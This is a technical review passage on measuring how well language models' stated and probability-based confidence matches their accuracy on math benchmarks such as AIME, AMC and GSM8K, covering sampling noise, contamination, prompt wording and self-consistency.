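Even on a fixed exam, a model's score is unsteady if there are few runs. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each and recommend at least ten runs for tests as small as the AIME. They put the standard deviation between runs at 5 to 15 points. The upper figure must be closer to a range, the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because sampling 30 independent answers can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points,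 and the largest in their AIME results is 8.9. Scores based on eight samples per problem are steadier but still vary. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% on AIME 2024 in three such evaluations.

### Which published gaps survive

A 30-problem exam can show large calibration gaps. Fan and colleagues report an ECE of 0.66 for the stated confidence of the starting Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, where its accuracy is 24%. The most conservative test counts the eight samples for each problem as a single observation, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.12 to 0.42 for the accuracy. Unless some bins were underconfident, the mean confidence was 0.90, so the model would be overconfident by 48 points even if its accuracy were at the top of that interval.

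Small values of ECE are harder to interpret. After training with Fan and colleagues' own method, ECE is 0.128 on AIME 2024 and 0.129 on AIME 2025. A perfectly calibrated model with its answers spread evenly over five bins would have an average ECE of about 0.05 if all 240 answers were independent, and about 0.11 if they carried only as much information as 46 independent answers. Much of the remaining error could therefore be noise.

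For differences between methods, it helps that the methods face the same problems. Miller's formula for the standard error of a difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂),

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across problems. If each model's overconfidence has a standard error of 0.07, which is typical for an effective sample of 46, the difference has a 95% interval of about ±0.14 at r = 0.5 and ±0.09 at r = 0.8. On AIME 2025, ordinary GRPO training leaves an ECE of 0.396 in Fan and colleagues' experiments, so the drop to 0.129 is probably real. But Ma and colleagues report 0.130 for DCPO, their own method of training for calibration, and 0.134 for an earlier one called RLCR. That difference means nothing.

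Fan and colleagues trained each main model three times with different random seeds and reported the standard deviation across the three runs. This captures variation from randomness in training, which extra samples from one trained model would miss. It doesn't capture variation from the choice of problems, because all three runs were tested on the same exams.

It also doesn't capture differences between laboratories, which can be much larger. Fan and colleagues reran DCPO and RLCR from the same starting model and got ECEs of 0.388 ± 0.014 and 0.345 ± 0.030 on AIME 2025, nearly three times the figures of Ma and colleagues. The two groups used different prompts, learning rates and limits on response length, and it's unclear which matters most. Hardware can also affect results. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran identical models on five computing clusters, and accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by up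 to 8 points.

Ma and colleagues give no intervals for their calibration results. For token-probability confidence after GRPO on AIME 2024, their results table lists an ECE of 0.370 and a positive calibration error of 0.505. These figures are inconsistent, because positive calibration error is only part of ECE and can't be larger than it. Ma and colleagues must have computed the two differently, so a reader can't safely combine them to recover the mean confidence.

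Pooling answers from several problem sets makes a reliability diagram smoother, but the diagram then describes the sets together instead of any one exam. Ma and colleagues combine two similar exams, AMC 2023 and AMC 2024. Fan and colleagues draw one curve per method from all seven mathematics sets and all three training runs, about 16,000 answers in total. Of these answers, 13% are to AIME problems and 73% are to problems from MATH-500 and a held-out part of their training collection, so a method could look well calibrated on this curve and still be badly overconfident on the AIME.

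The curves have 95% Wilson intervals, but these treat all 16,000 answers as independent, even though the answers are to only 1,181 problems. Each MATH-500 problem contributes 12 answers. If the correlation ρ between those 12 answers were 0.6 and all of them fell in the same bin, the intervals should be almost three times as wide. The curves also use equal-mass bins, while the reported ECE uses ten equal-width bins, so a reader can't check one against the other.

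A better method is to resample whole problems. The researcher draws 30 problems at random from the exam, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers to each, recomputes ECE, and does this thousands of times. The spread of the results reflects the choice of problems as well as the sampling of answers, although ECE is still biased upward.

### Errors that more data would not fix

Some distortions would remain even with thousands of samples, such as those from contamination, or training on the test problems. To detect contamination on AIME 2024, Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on that exam and AIME 2025, using human contestants' scores to allow for any change in difficulty. Many models scored 10–20 points higher on the 2024 exam than this comparison predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller for the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament,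 a less prominent contest. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of work on training small reasoning models, some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory.

Even new exams can be partly contaminated. Balunovic and colleagues found that eight of the 30 problems on AIME 2025 resembled problems already online, though most of the eight were easy.

Contamination probably makes overconfidence look smaller. Suppose a model states 0.9 for every answer and solves 20% of unfamiliar problems. If it has memorised the answers to six of the 30, its accuracy rises to 36%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 70 points to 54, which moves the point in the diagram up towards the diagonal. Contamination could also make overconfidence look larger if a model recognises a problem, becomes more confident and still gets it wrong.

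The results of Fan and colleagues fit the first pattern. The starting Qwen3-8B is most accurate on AIME 2024 and least accurate on AIME 2026, and its ECE rises from 0.66 to 0.75 as its accuracy falls. The exams may also differ in difficulty, so these results don't prove contamination. But Alibaba released Qwen3 in 2025, before AIME 2026 took place, so contamination can't explain why the model looks overconfident on that exam.

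Wrong reference answers have the opposite effect. If the answer key is wrong for one problem in 30, a model that reliably solves that problem loses 3.3 points of accuracy, and its confident, correct answers count as confident mistakes. A wrong answer would rarely match the faulty key by luck, so errors in the key nearly always exaggerate overconfidence. They matter most for strong models. At a true accuracy of 97%, one error in the key would double the apparent error rate. A grading program that fails to read a correct answer has the same effect.

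Limits on response length can make a model look more or less overconfident in a reliability diagram. If a solution reaches the limit before the model boxes an answer, it normally counts as wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits reduced accuracy, and that responses close to a limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always incorrect. A researcher who derives confidence from token probabilities can still include these failures, which lower the accuracy of their bins. Stated confidence usually comes after the answer, so a truncated solution usually has none. Leaving such solutions out removes mostly failures on hard problems, which makes the model look more accurate and less overconfident than it is.

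## Confidence that models state in words

A researcher can get a stated confidence from a single response, without access to the model's probabilities. This makes it the easiest kind of confidence to collect from a commercial chatbot. But the number is text like the rest of the response, so it depends on how the researcher words the request, and it is sometimes missing.

### Asking for a number

Ma and colleagues ask for the model's confidence in the same prompt as the problem. After telling the model to box its answer, they add "Also output your confidence for this answer" and ask for a number "between 0 (complete uncertainty) and 1 (full confidence)". They also give an example, "Confidence: 0.83".

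This wording makes the scale ambiguous. Someone who is completely uncertain whether an answer is right might reasonably say 0, but a probability of 0 means that the answer is certainly wrong. Fan and colleagues avoid the problem by asking for the probability that the final answer is correct. If the ambiguity has any effect, it should lower stated confidence, so it can't explain overconfidence.

Researchers can also ask for confidence in a second turn, after the model has answered. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses this method. Each model sees a multiple-choice question with its own earlier answer and must pick one of ten phrases, with no reasoning allowed. Each phrase covers a tenth of the scale, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) through "Better than even" (0.5 to 0.6) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Models usually state high values, and a scale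 like this can't separate an answer with a 9% chance of being wrong from one with a 1% chance, because both fall under "Almost certain".

Asking for a confidence in a second turn can't affect the answer, but asking in the first prompt might. Before GRPO training, Qwen3-8B averaged 46.4% on the five mathematics tests of Ma and colleagues when they asked for a confidence, and 49.0% in the runs from which they took token probabilities. Accuracy was lower with the request on all five tests, both before and after training. Each difference is small enough to be noise, but all ten go the same way, which suggests that the request may lower accuracy.

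Another approach is to ask for several candidate answers, each with its own probability, in the hope that listing alternatives makes the model leave some probability for them. Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026), in *DirEAG*, compared this with a plain request on three sets of school-level word problems. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Problems | Request | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
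| GSM8K | One answer | 75.8% | 0.215 | 0.708 |
| GSM8K | Five guesses | 58.5% | 0.302 | 0.855 |
| SVAMP | One answer | 77.8% | 0.192 | 0.631 |
| SVAMP | Five guesses | 83.1% | 0.143 | 0.642 |
| GSM-Hard | One answer | 35.2% | 0.595 | 0.666 |
| GSM-Hard | Five guesses | 37.9% | 0.551 | 0.719 |

Asking for five guesses improved discrimination on all three sets, but on GSM8K it lowered accuracy by 17 points and made calibration worse. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell further, from 53% to 7%, and its ECE rose from 0.45 to 0.82. Perhaps it listed numbers instead of working through the problem.

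The tone of the request also affects the confidence a model states. Xu and colleagues gave a model each problem under five prompts, ranging from cautious to highly confident. They argue that the same stated confidence means different things under different prompts, so their method learns a separate correction for each prompt from problems with known answers. Even a simple average over the five prompts lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on GSM-Hard from 0.595 to 0.133, while its accuracy rose only from 35% to 46%. Since mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, it was at most 0.59 after averaging, compared with about 0.95 under the plain request if no bin was underconfident.

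### What earlier studies found

In an early study, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic tasks called CalibratedMath and showed that a model can learn to state its confidence. Two later studies tested models without such training. According to Xu and colleagues, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human preferences, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that models asked for their confidence were still often overconfident. Both findings can be true because token probabilities can also be badly calibrated.

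Later work mostly supports the second finding. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state a confidence near the maximum more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. In some of the tests for *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60–78 points above accuracy. The worst cases combined low accuracy, token probabilities spread over several options, and high stated confidence. Rewording the request as a question about percentages changed the gap by less than 0.10 for four of the five models, and all five remained overconfident.

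Evidence on the calibration of reasoning models is mixed. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on questions that mostly require knowledge rather than mathematics. The models often stated confidence above 85% when they were wrong, and they became more overconfident with longer reasoning. But *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Both findings can be true, since training a model to reason differs from letting it reason for longer.

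### The AMC diagrams

The most direct evidence on competition mathematics comes from Ma and colleagues, who pooled the 2023 and 2024 AMC problems and drew a reliability diagram for each of several starting models of different families and sizes. Every model had an ECE above 0.3, and in most bins the accuracy bar was well below the diagonal.

In describing the diagrams, Ma and colleagues don't specify whether the confidence is stated or derived. Their results for Qwen3-8B suggest that it is stated:

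| Starting Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023, stated confidence | 61.8% | 0.370 | 0.567 |
| AMC 2024, stated confidence | 43.3% | 0.492 | 0.627 |
| AMC 2023, token probabilities | 63.2% | 0.204 | 0.832 |
| AMC 2024, token probabilities | 49.4% | 0.329 | 0.759 |

Pooling two tests can make gaps in the same bin cancel but can't make them larger, so the pooled ECE is at most the weighted average of the two tests' separate ECEs. Because the exams are about the same length, that limit is roughly 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.43 for stated confidence. If the diagrams include Qwen3-8B, only its stated confidence could have produced a pooled ECE above 0.3.

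The finding does not necessarily apply to every model or kind of confidence. Elsewhere in the paper, the starting Qwen3-14B has an ECE of 0.189 on AMC 2023 and 0.267 on AMC 2024. These figures are close to the token-probability results for the 8B model, so they probably measure the same thing. In the same table, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has ECEs of 0.635 and 0.670, with accuracies of 9% and 8%.

Sampling noise can't explain errors this large. Even if each of the roughly 90 problems counted only once, the 95% interval for Qwen3-8B's pooled accuracy would be about ±10 points, while its stated confidence is off by about 43 points. The AUROCs, 0.567 and 0.627, are little better than chance.

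### Bunching at a few high values

Stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones poorly because models give nearly the same numbers to both. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled ten responses to each question in DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems for training models, using Qwen3-8B, Google's Gemma4-E2B and the Allen Institute's OLMo3-7B. All three models mostly stated a few high values, and fewer than 5% of their responses had a confidence below 0.5. Confidence in wrong answers clustered at the same high values as confidence in right ones.

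Bayes' rule shows what this does to a reliability diagram. Let a be the model's accuracy on the test, and let R(c) be the share of right answers with confidence c divided by the share of wrong answers with confidence c. Then, among the answers with confidence c,

odds of being correct = a/(1 − a) × R(c).

If stated confidence has the same distribution for right and wrong answers, R(c) is 1 for every c. Accuracy at every confidence level then equals the overall accuracy a, and the diagram is a horizontal line at that height. To be calibrated at 0.95, the model needs 19 right answers for every wrong one at that confidence. If it gets half the answers on a test right, it has to state 0.95 for right answers at 19 times the rate it does for wrong ones. At 20% accuracy, which is typical of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the rate has to be 76 times as high.

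Bunching also leaves the left half of the diagram nearly empty. Four samples for each of about 90 AMC problems give about 360 answers. If 5% of them have a confidence below 0.5, the five bins in that half share only 18 answers, and a bar based on three or four answers can have almost any height. Having most bars below the diagonal is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence. The one or two bars at the right mostly determine the ECE because they hold nearly all the answers.

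### Answers without a confidence

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReFIne*, trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to end each solution with an assessment of their own reasoning and a confidence score from 0 to 10. For comparison, they trained "plain" models on ordinary solutions, rewarded them only for correct answers, and then asked them for a confidence score. The ReFIne models gave one almost every time. The plain models often didn't, as these shares of responses with a confidence score show:

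| Plain model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 5.9% | 29.9% | 44.9% |
| 4B | 6.1% | 70.0% | 98.3% |
| 8B | 5.2% | 60.1% | 91.7% |

On AIME 2024, a rate of 6% means that only about two answers per run have a confidence score. Sun and colleagues point out that calibration measures based on so few answers are meaningless. The plain 4B model's ECE of 0.119 looks better than the 0.204 of the 4B ReFIne model, which gave a score for every answer. The plain 4B and 8B models also have identical AUROCs, 0.750 with a standard deviation of 0.354. Two runs with AUROCs of 0.5 and 1 would give these figures. AUROC needs at least one right and one wrong answer with a score, and most of the ten runs probably lacked one or the other.

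More runs would not solve the problem, because stated confidence is missing more often on hard problems, as with truncated solutions. Suppose a model solves 45 of 50 easy problems and 10 of 50 hard ones, and would state a confidence of 0.9 for all of them. Its accuracy is 55%, so it is overconfident by 35 points. But if it states its confidence for only 30 of the easy problems and three of the hard ones, about 28 of those 33 answers will be right. Its accuracy on them is about 84%, so it looks overconfident by only 6 points.

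A calibration result for stated confidence should be reported with the share of answers it covers. If a model states a confidence for 6% of its answers and the average is 0.9, the average over all its answers could have been anything from 0.05 to 0.99. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* separates whether a model gives a readable confidence from whether that confidence is calibrated. Its averages include only prompts for which at least 80% of responses had a readable confidence.

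The low rates for the plain models probably come from their extra training on solutions that stated no confidence. When Ma and colleagues used their own prompt with the original Qwen3-8B, only 1.6% of responses broke the required format.

### Why the numbers are too high

Rounding is too small an effect to explain the errors on the AMC. Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to state their confidence in steps of 5%, which helps explain why so few distinct values occur. But rounding to the nearest 5% changes a value by at most 2.5 percentage points, and always rounding up changes it by less than 5. The errors are about ten times as large.

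A more plausible explanation is that models imitate human writing. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they express it. Few written solutions end by giving the answer a 35% chance of being correct, so a model that imitates them would rarely do so either. The effect of tone fits this explanation, since a cautious prompt calls for cautious text.

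A study of logic puzzles, not mathematics, offers some support for the idea that models imitate how people express confidence. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short stories about an object hidden in one of three boxes. The model can work out where the object is if the story rules out two boxes, but should be uncertain if it rules out only one. On 300 stories that ruled out only one box, the model was wrongly certain in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence with words such as "is" or "might be", and in 27% when it could answer "I don't know". When it gave a score from 1 to 5, it chose 5 in 80% of cases. People often write "might" but rarely write calibrated scores, so imitation would produce this pattern.

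The 80% figure may exaggerate the problem. The model gave its score without first giving an answer, so a 5 could mean certainty that the question had no definite answer. The researchers also switched off the model's long reasoning.

Later training seems to increase overconfidence, so imitation of human text can't be the whole explanation. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models were often more overconfident after training on human preferences than before it.

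Another explanation is that ordinary training with RLVR rewards only the answer, so the model has no incentive to state its confidence accurately. Evidence from inside models is consistent with this. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that Miao and Ungar (2026) found one direction in a model's internal activity that carries information about calibration, and an orthogonal direction that carries the confidence the model will state. A model could therefore have useful information about its chance of being right without using it when it states its confidence.

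Rewarding the stated confidence directly helps. Sun and colleagues added a reward based on the Brier score, and their 8B model had an AUROC of 0.713 on MATH-500, against 0.511 for the plain model. The comparison is imperfect because the plain model gave a confidence for only 60% of its answers. The lack of such a reward explains why stated confidence is uninformative, but not why it is too high rather than too low.

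Some of that influence may be a default towards certainty. Mazzaccara and colleagues examined Qwen3-4B's features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken. Certainty came from a broad set of features active in both kinds of story, while uncertainty depended on a small set that could override them. When the researchers weakened the 20 most important uncertainty features, the model stopped hedging altogether on stories where it had hedged correctly, but weakening the corresponding certainty features had no effect.

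Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of the 34 errors the model had made in words and 30 of the 82 it had made by not answering "I don't know". But it corrected only one of the 241 errors in numerical scores, where the model had put an average probability of 95% on writing "5". Whatever makes the model hedge in words therefore has little effect on its numerical scores. *Wired for Overconfidence* describes a similar mechanism in other instruction-tuned models, in which a small set of components produces high confidence scores whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting only the ten most important components greatly improved calibration. These results show how a model produces high scores, but not how training made them the default.

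The last explanation is that a model is biased toward its own answer because it has written a long argument for it before stating a confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes other research suggesting that a model computes its confidence while writing the answer and retrieves it when asked. Mei and colleagues tested whether a second look would help by giving the reasoning to a model again, telling it to find flaws, and asking how likely the original answer was to be correct. In one case, a model had given 1961 as the date of an artist's commission, with 75% confidence. The correct date was 1969, and the confidence fell to 20% after the second look.

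This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so commitment is at best part of the explanation. Even the improvements are hard to interpret, because telling an overconfident model to look for flaws could lower its confidence in right and wrong answers alike. That would reduce ECE without making the model better at recognising its mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that their trained models lowered their confidence when the researchers deliberately damaged a correct solution, so a model can respond to the quality of what it has written. In the logic puzzles, Qwen3-4B gave its excessive scores before writing any solution, so a model can be overconfident before it has committed to an argument.

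## Confidence derived from probabilities and repeated samples

A model's stated confidence is one of many numbers it might have written, and it often leaves out information the model has. To recover that information, researchers read the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, or run the same problem many times and count how often the answers agree. Both methods give a number between 0 and 1, but that number is not necessarily the probability that the answer is right.

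### The probability of a text

The probability that a model writes a particular solution is the product of its token probabilities:

P(solution) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i given the problem and all earlier tokens. For any long text this product is tiny. If a solution has 1,000 tokens and each has probability 0.99, the product is 0.00004. At 7,000 tokens, roughly what GPT-5 writes for an AIME problem, it is about 3 × 10⁻³¹.

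A solution this improbable can still be almost certainly right, because there are countless ways to write a correct solution and the model has to pick one. The probability of reaching an answer a is a sum over all of them:

P(answer a) = Σ P(solution), over every solution that ends in a.

A model can give the same answer most of the time even when each solution it might write is very improbable. For example, there are 112 values of n from 1 to 840 for which n² − n is divisible by 60. If 10³⁰ different solutions end in 112, and each has a probability of 9 × 10⁻³¹, the model gives the right answer nine times out of ten. Adding up these probabilities gives only the probability that the model gives the answer, not the probability that the answer is correct, since a model that always makes the same mistake gives its wrong answer with probability 1.

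The raw product of token probabilities also tends to be lower for longer solutions. If each token has a probability of 0.99, adding a 100-token check to the end of a solution multiplies its probability by 0.37, although the check probably makes the answer more reliable.

The usual remedy is length normalisation, which takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n). In the example this is 0.99 at any length. But most tokens in a solution are easy to predict, because they finish a word or copy an expression from the line above, and mistakes tend to come from a few real choices. If one token out of 1,000 has a probability of 0.1 and the rest have 0.99, the geometric mean falls from 0.990 to 0.988, so a doubtful step barely changes the mean even when it decides the answer.

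### Token probabilities compared with stated confidence

Ma and colleagues measured both kinds of confidence for the starting Qwen3-8B. They define token-based confidence as the raw product of token probabilities, but their results can't have come from that formula. It would make confidence close to zero for every answer, so ECE would nearly equal accuracy, which is about 0.85 on MATH-500 and 0.28 on AIME 2024. The reported ECE values are 0.075 and 0.461.

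The geometric mean of the token probabilities is the most likely alternative. A plot of average confidence during training, apparently of the same measure, starts at about 0.88, which is ordinary for a geometric mean but impossible for the product of the probabilities over a long text. The plot doesn't quite fit the results table, though. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, which is 0.80 over the five tests, so Ma and colleagues may have used different formulas or different answers for the plot and the table.

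| Starting Qwen3-8B | ECE, tokens | ECE, stated | AUROC, tokens | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.075 | 0.115 | 0.743 | 0.566 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.461 | 0.534 | 0.750 | 0.674 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.486 | 0.665 | 0.796 | 0.612 |
| Average of five tests | 0.311 | 0.435 | 0.776 | 0.609 |

The average also includes the two AMC exams. Ma and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.796 for token probabilities, but their five values average 0.776. The reported figure matches their AIME 2025 value, so it is probably a copying error.

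Token probabilities did better than stated confidence on every test by both measures, though the two sets of figures come from separate runs with different prompts. The difference in AUROC matters most. Stated confidence, at 0.609, is only slightly better than chance, while token probabilities, at 0.776, are good enough to help choose which answers to check. Token probabilities therefore tend to be lower when the model is wrong, but its stated confidence reflects little of this difference. The token-based values are still poor estimates of the probability of being right, with an ECE of almost 0.5 on the AIME, which is far too large to be noise.

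### The probability of the final answer

A researcher can avoid the problem of length by looking only at the tokens of the final answer, but the working has nearly settled the answer by the time the model writes it. In the counting problem, a model that has found eight remainders and written "8 × 14 =" will write 112 with a probability close to 1. A model that has found only two remainders and written "2 × 14 =" will write 28 with a similar probability. Both answers follow from the working that precedes them, which is mostly what the probability of the answer tokens measures.

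Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems with free-form answers from GSM8K and the multilingual PolyMath. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.102 for the geometric mean of token probabilities over the whole response and 0.147 for the answer tokens alone, which was worse than the 0.135 for stated confidence.

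*Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) made an earlier comparison on four Mistral and Mixtral models, using the ordinary average of the token probabilities instead of the geometric mean. On GSM8K, the answer tokens again had a higher ECE than the whole solution for all four models, but on MathQA, which is multiple-choice, they had a lower ECE for all four. Perhaps a model has to guess when its result matches none of the choices, which lowers the probability of the letter it picks.

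### Asking for "True" or "False"

To compute P(True), the researcher shows the model the problem and its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. Wang and colleagues credit the method to Kadavath and colleagues (2022). The method resembles asking the model to state its confidence, but the model doesn't have to produce a number, and the result isn't limited to a few round values.

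Of the three token-based methods that Wang and colleagues tested, P(True) had the lowest ECE in seven of eight comparisons. Its best result, 0.070 for the base model Mixtral-8×7B on GSM8K, is misleading because most answers fell into a few bins. Its Brier score there was 0.201, worse than the 0.156 of a method based on repeated samples that had a much higher ECE. P(True)'s ECE on GSM8K also varied greatly between versions of Mistral-7B, from 0.127 for the base model, whose prompt included eight examples of the task, to 0.406 for the instruction-tuned version, whose prompt contained only an instruction.

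### Averaging over the digits

Stated confidence has a probability distribution behind it too. When a model writes "0.9", it might have been almost as likely to write "0.6", and the text doesn't reveal this. Fan and colleagues recover the distribution by reading the probabilities at the point where the model writes its confidence. Let q₁ and q₀ be the probabilities that the number starts with 1 or 0, scaled to add up to 1, and let D be the average of the first decimal digit, weighted by the probability of each digit. The confidence is then

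c = q₁ + q₀ × D/10.

Suppose the model's first digit is 0 with probability 0.9, and its next digit is then 9 with probability 0.6, 8 with probability 0.3 and 5 with probability 0.1. Then D is 8.3 and c is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.83, or about 0.85. If the probability of the digit 5 were higher, c would fall, even if the model still wrote 0.9.

For the starting Qwen3-8B, this raised average AUROC from 0.644 to 0.765 across the seven mathematics sets, and from 0.663 to 0.829 on MATH-500. Stated confidence therefore discriminates poorly in large part because it reduces a distribution to one sampled, rounded number.

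Calibration hardly improved. Average ECE fell from 0.472 to 0.442, and part of that drop may be an artefact, because the formula ignores the second decimal and a distribution centred on 0.95 therefore yields about 0.9. In a single run with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, AUROC rose slightly but ECE worsened from 0.531 to 0.557. The digit probabilities rank answers better, but the confidence values are still too high overall.

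### Agreement among samples

The other family of methods uses only the final answers. The researcher samples k solutions and uses the most common answer's share of them as the confidence. Researchers call this self-consistency, after a method that uses majority voting to raise accuracy.

In the earlier example, 11 of 20 solutions to the counting problem gave 112, a share of 0.55. Six gave 28, and suppose that the other three all gave different numbers. Wang and colleagues also tried two other formulas. One uses the number of different answers, here five, and gives 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. The other takes the majority answer's share in a head-to-head count against each rival and multiplies these shares together, which gives 11/17 × (11/12)³, or about 0.50. The same 20 solutions yield three confidences, and there is no theoretical reason to treat any of them as the probability that 112 is right. In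 Wang and colleagues' tests, the majority's share worked best across different kinds of problem. Counting different answers failed on multiple-choice problems, where the options limit the number of different answers.

With few samples, the majority answer's share is a rough estimate of how often the model would give that answer in the long run. For 11 out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.34 to 0.74. The share is also biased upwards, because the majority answer is selected for being the most frequent in the sample. If a model gives each of two answers with probability 0.5, the leading answer's share averages 0.69 with four samples, 0.59 with 20 and 0.56 with 50.

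An agreement score means little without the sampling temperature, because temperature changes how often solutions agree. Near zero, all 20 solutions would be almost identical, so agreement would be close to 1 for right and wrong answers alike. Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023), in *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, sampled ten solutions per problem at temperature 1. When they repeated the tests with LLaMA2-70B at lower temperatures, its calibration improved.

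Calibration also depends on whether the model writes its solutions in words or as code. On a version of GSM8K with very large numbers, GPT-3.5-turbo had an ECE of 0.13 when it wrote its solutions in words. When it wrote Python programs that were then executed, ECE fell to 0.05 and accuracy rose from 55% to 63%. Kabra and colleagues found that solutions written as programs resembled each other more. Part of the improvement may come from removing arithmetic errors, which make a model's answers vary even when its method is correct.

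A reliability diagram based on majority answers has one data point per problem. The two AIME papers from one year therefore give 30 points, whether the researcher samples eight solutions per problem or a thousand. Sampling more solutions places each point more accurately along the confidence axis but doesn't add outcomes.

### Base models that answer at once

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of agreement between sampled responses, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, with more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 50 responses at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the responses as the confidence. They call a model semantically calibrated if this share matches how often the largest group is right. For mathematics,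 they grouped responses by their final answer.

Two of the four test sets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, were mathematical. OpenMathInstruct-2 consists mainly of competition-level problems generated from MATH. The other two sets were trivia and factual questions. Each model saw five examples in one of three styles: a bare answer, a full sentence, or a chain of thought followed by an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues measured miscalibration with smooth ECE, using a fixed width of 0.05 instead of the automatic width that Nakkiran had helped to devise.

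Nearly all base models that answered immediately, with a bare answer or a sentence, were well calibrated on all four sets, even those with under a billion parameters. No one had trained them to be calibrated, or even to answer questions.

A model can be calibrated in this sense even if it solves few problems. One that guesses at competition problems without writing out its working and gets 10% right is calibrated if its most common answer typically makes up about 10% of its samples. Some models, especially Qwen's, wrote out their working even when the examples showed bare answers. In that setting, Nakkiran and colleagues discarded responses to mathematics problems longer than 15 characters, which introduces a small selection effect.

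Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to see which stage of training was responsible. The base model and a version trained to imitate good responses were fairly well calibrated. A version further trained on preferences between pairs of responses was much worse calibrated.

### Why agreement can be calibrated without training for it

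Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the calibration of base models to the cross-entropy loss that pretraining minimises. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to real text.

Suppose that whenever a model's majority answer has a share of 0.7, it is right only 60% of the time. A simple correction would lower the loss. Multiply the probability of every response that ends in the majority answer by 9/14, then rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The share becomes 0.6, and the average loss on these questions falls by

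0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023.

Likewise, raising the probability of an underconfident model's majority answer can reduce its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when its loss cannot be reduced by raising or lowering the majority answer's probability by an amount that depends on that answer's share.

They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This is plausible, since the purpose of pretraining is to reduce the loss, but they have only partial theoretical support for it.

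What remains is whether the correction is easy to learn, and here the difficulty is that a model writes one token at a time. To make the majority answer less likely, it has to adjust its choices from the first token on. Let p be the probability of a candidate for the next token, and let g be the probability that the response will end in the majority answer if the model picks that token. For a correction factor r, such as the 9/14 above, the new probability of the token is proportional to

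p × (1 + (r − 1)g).

The formula multiplies a token's probability by r if the token makes the majority answer certain (g = 1), and leaves it unchanged if the token rules that answer out (g = 0). Once a model can predict g, only a small calculation remains. So a base model should be calibrated when it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer.

This is easy for a question about the capital of France, but usually not for a competition problem with a long solution, because the model writes out the working to find an answer it couldn't give at the start. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after a chain of thought. It also gives none for models trained on rewards or preferences, because that training doesn't minimise cross-entropy on real text.

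Testing how well a model can predict the spread of its own final answers requires no answer key, because it doesn't matter which answers are right. Nakkiran and colleagues added a small set of weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained these weights to predict the spread of the model's final answers to GSM8K problems from the question alone. Calibration error was low where the predictions were accurate. Predictions were poor and calibration error was high for every model that used a chain of thought, and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences.

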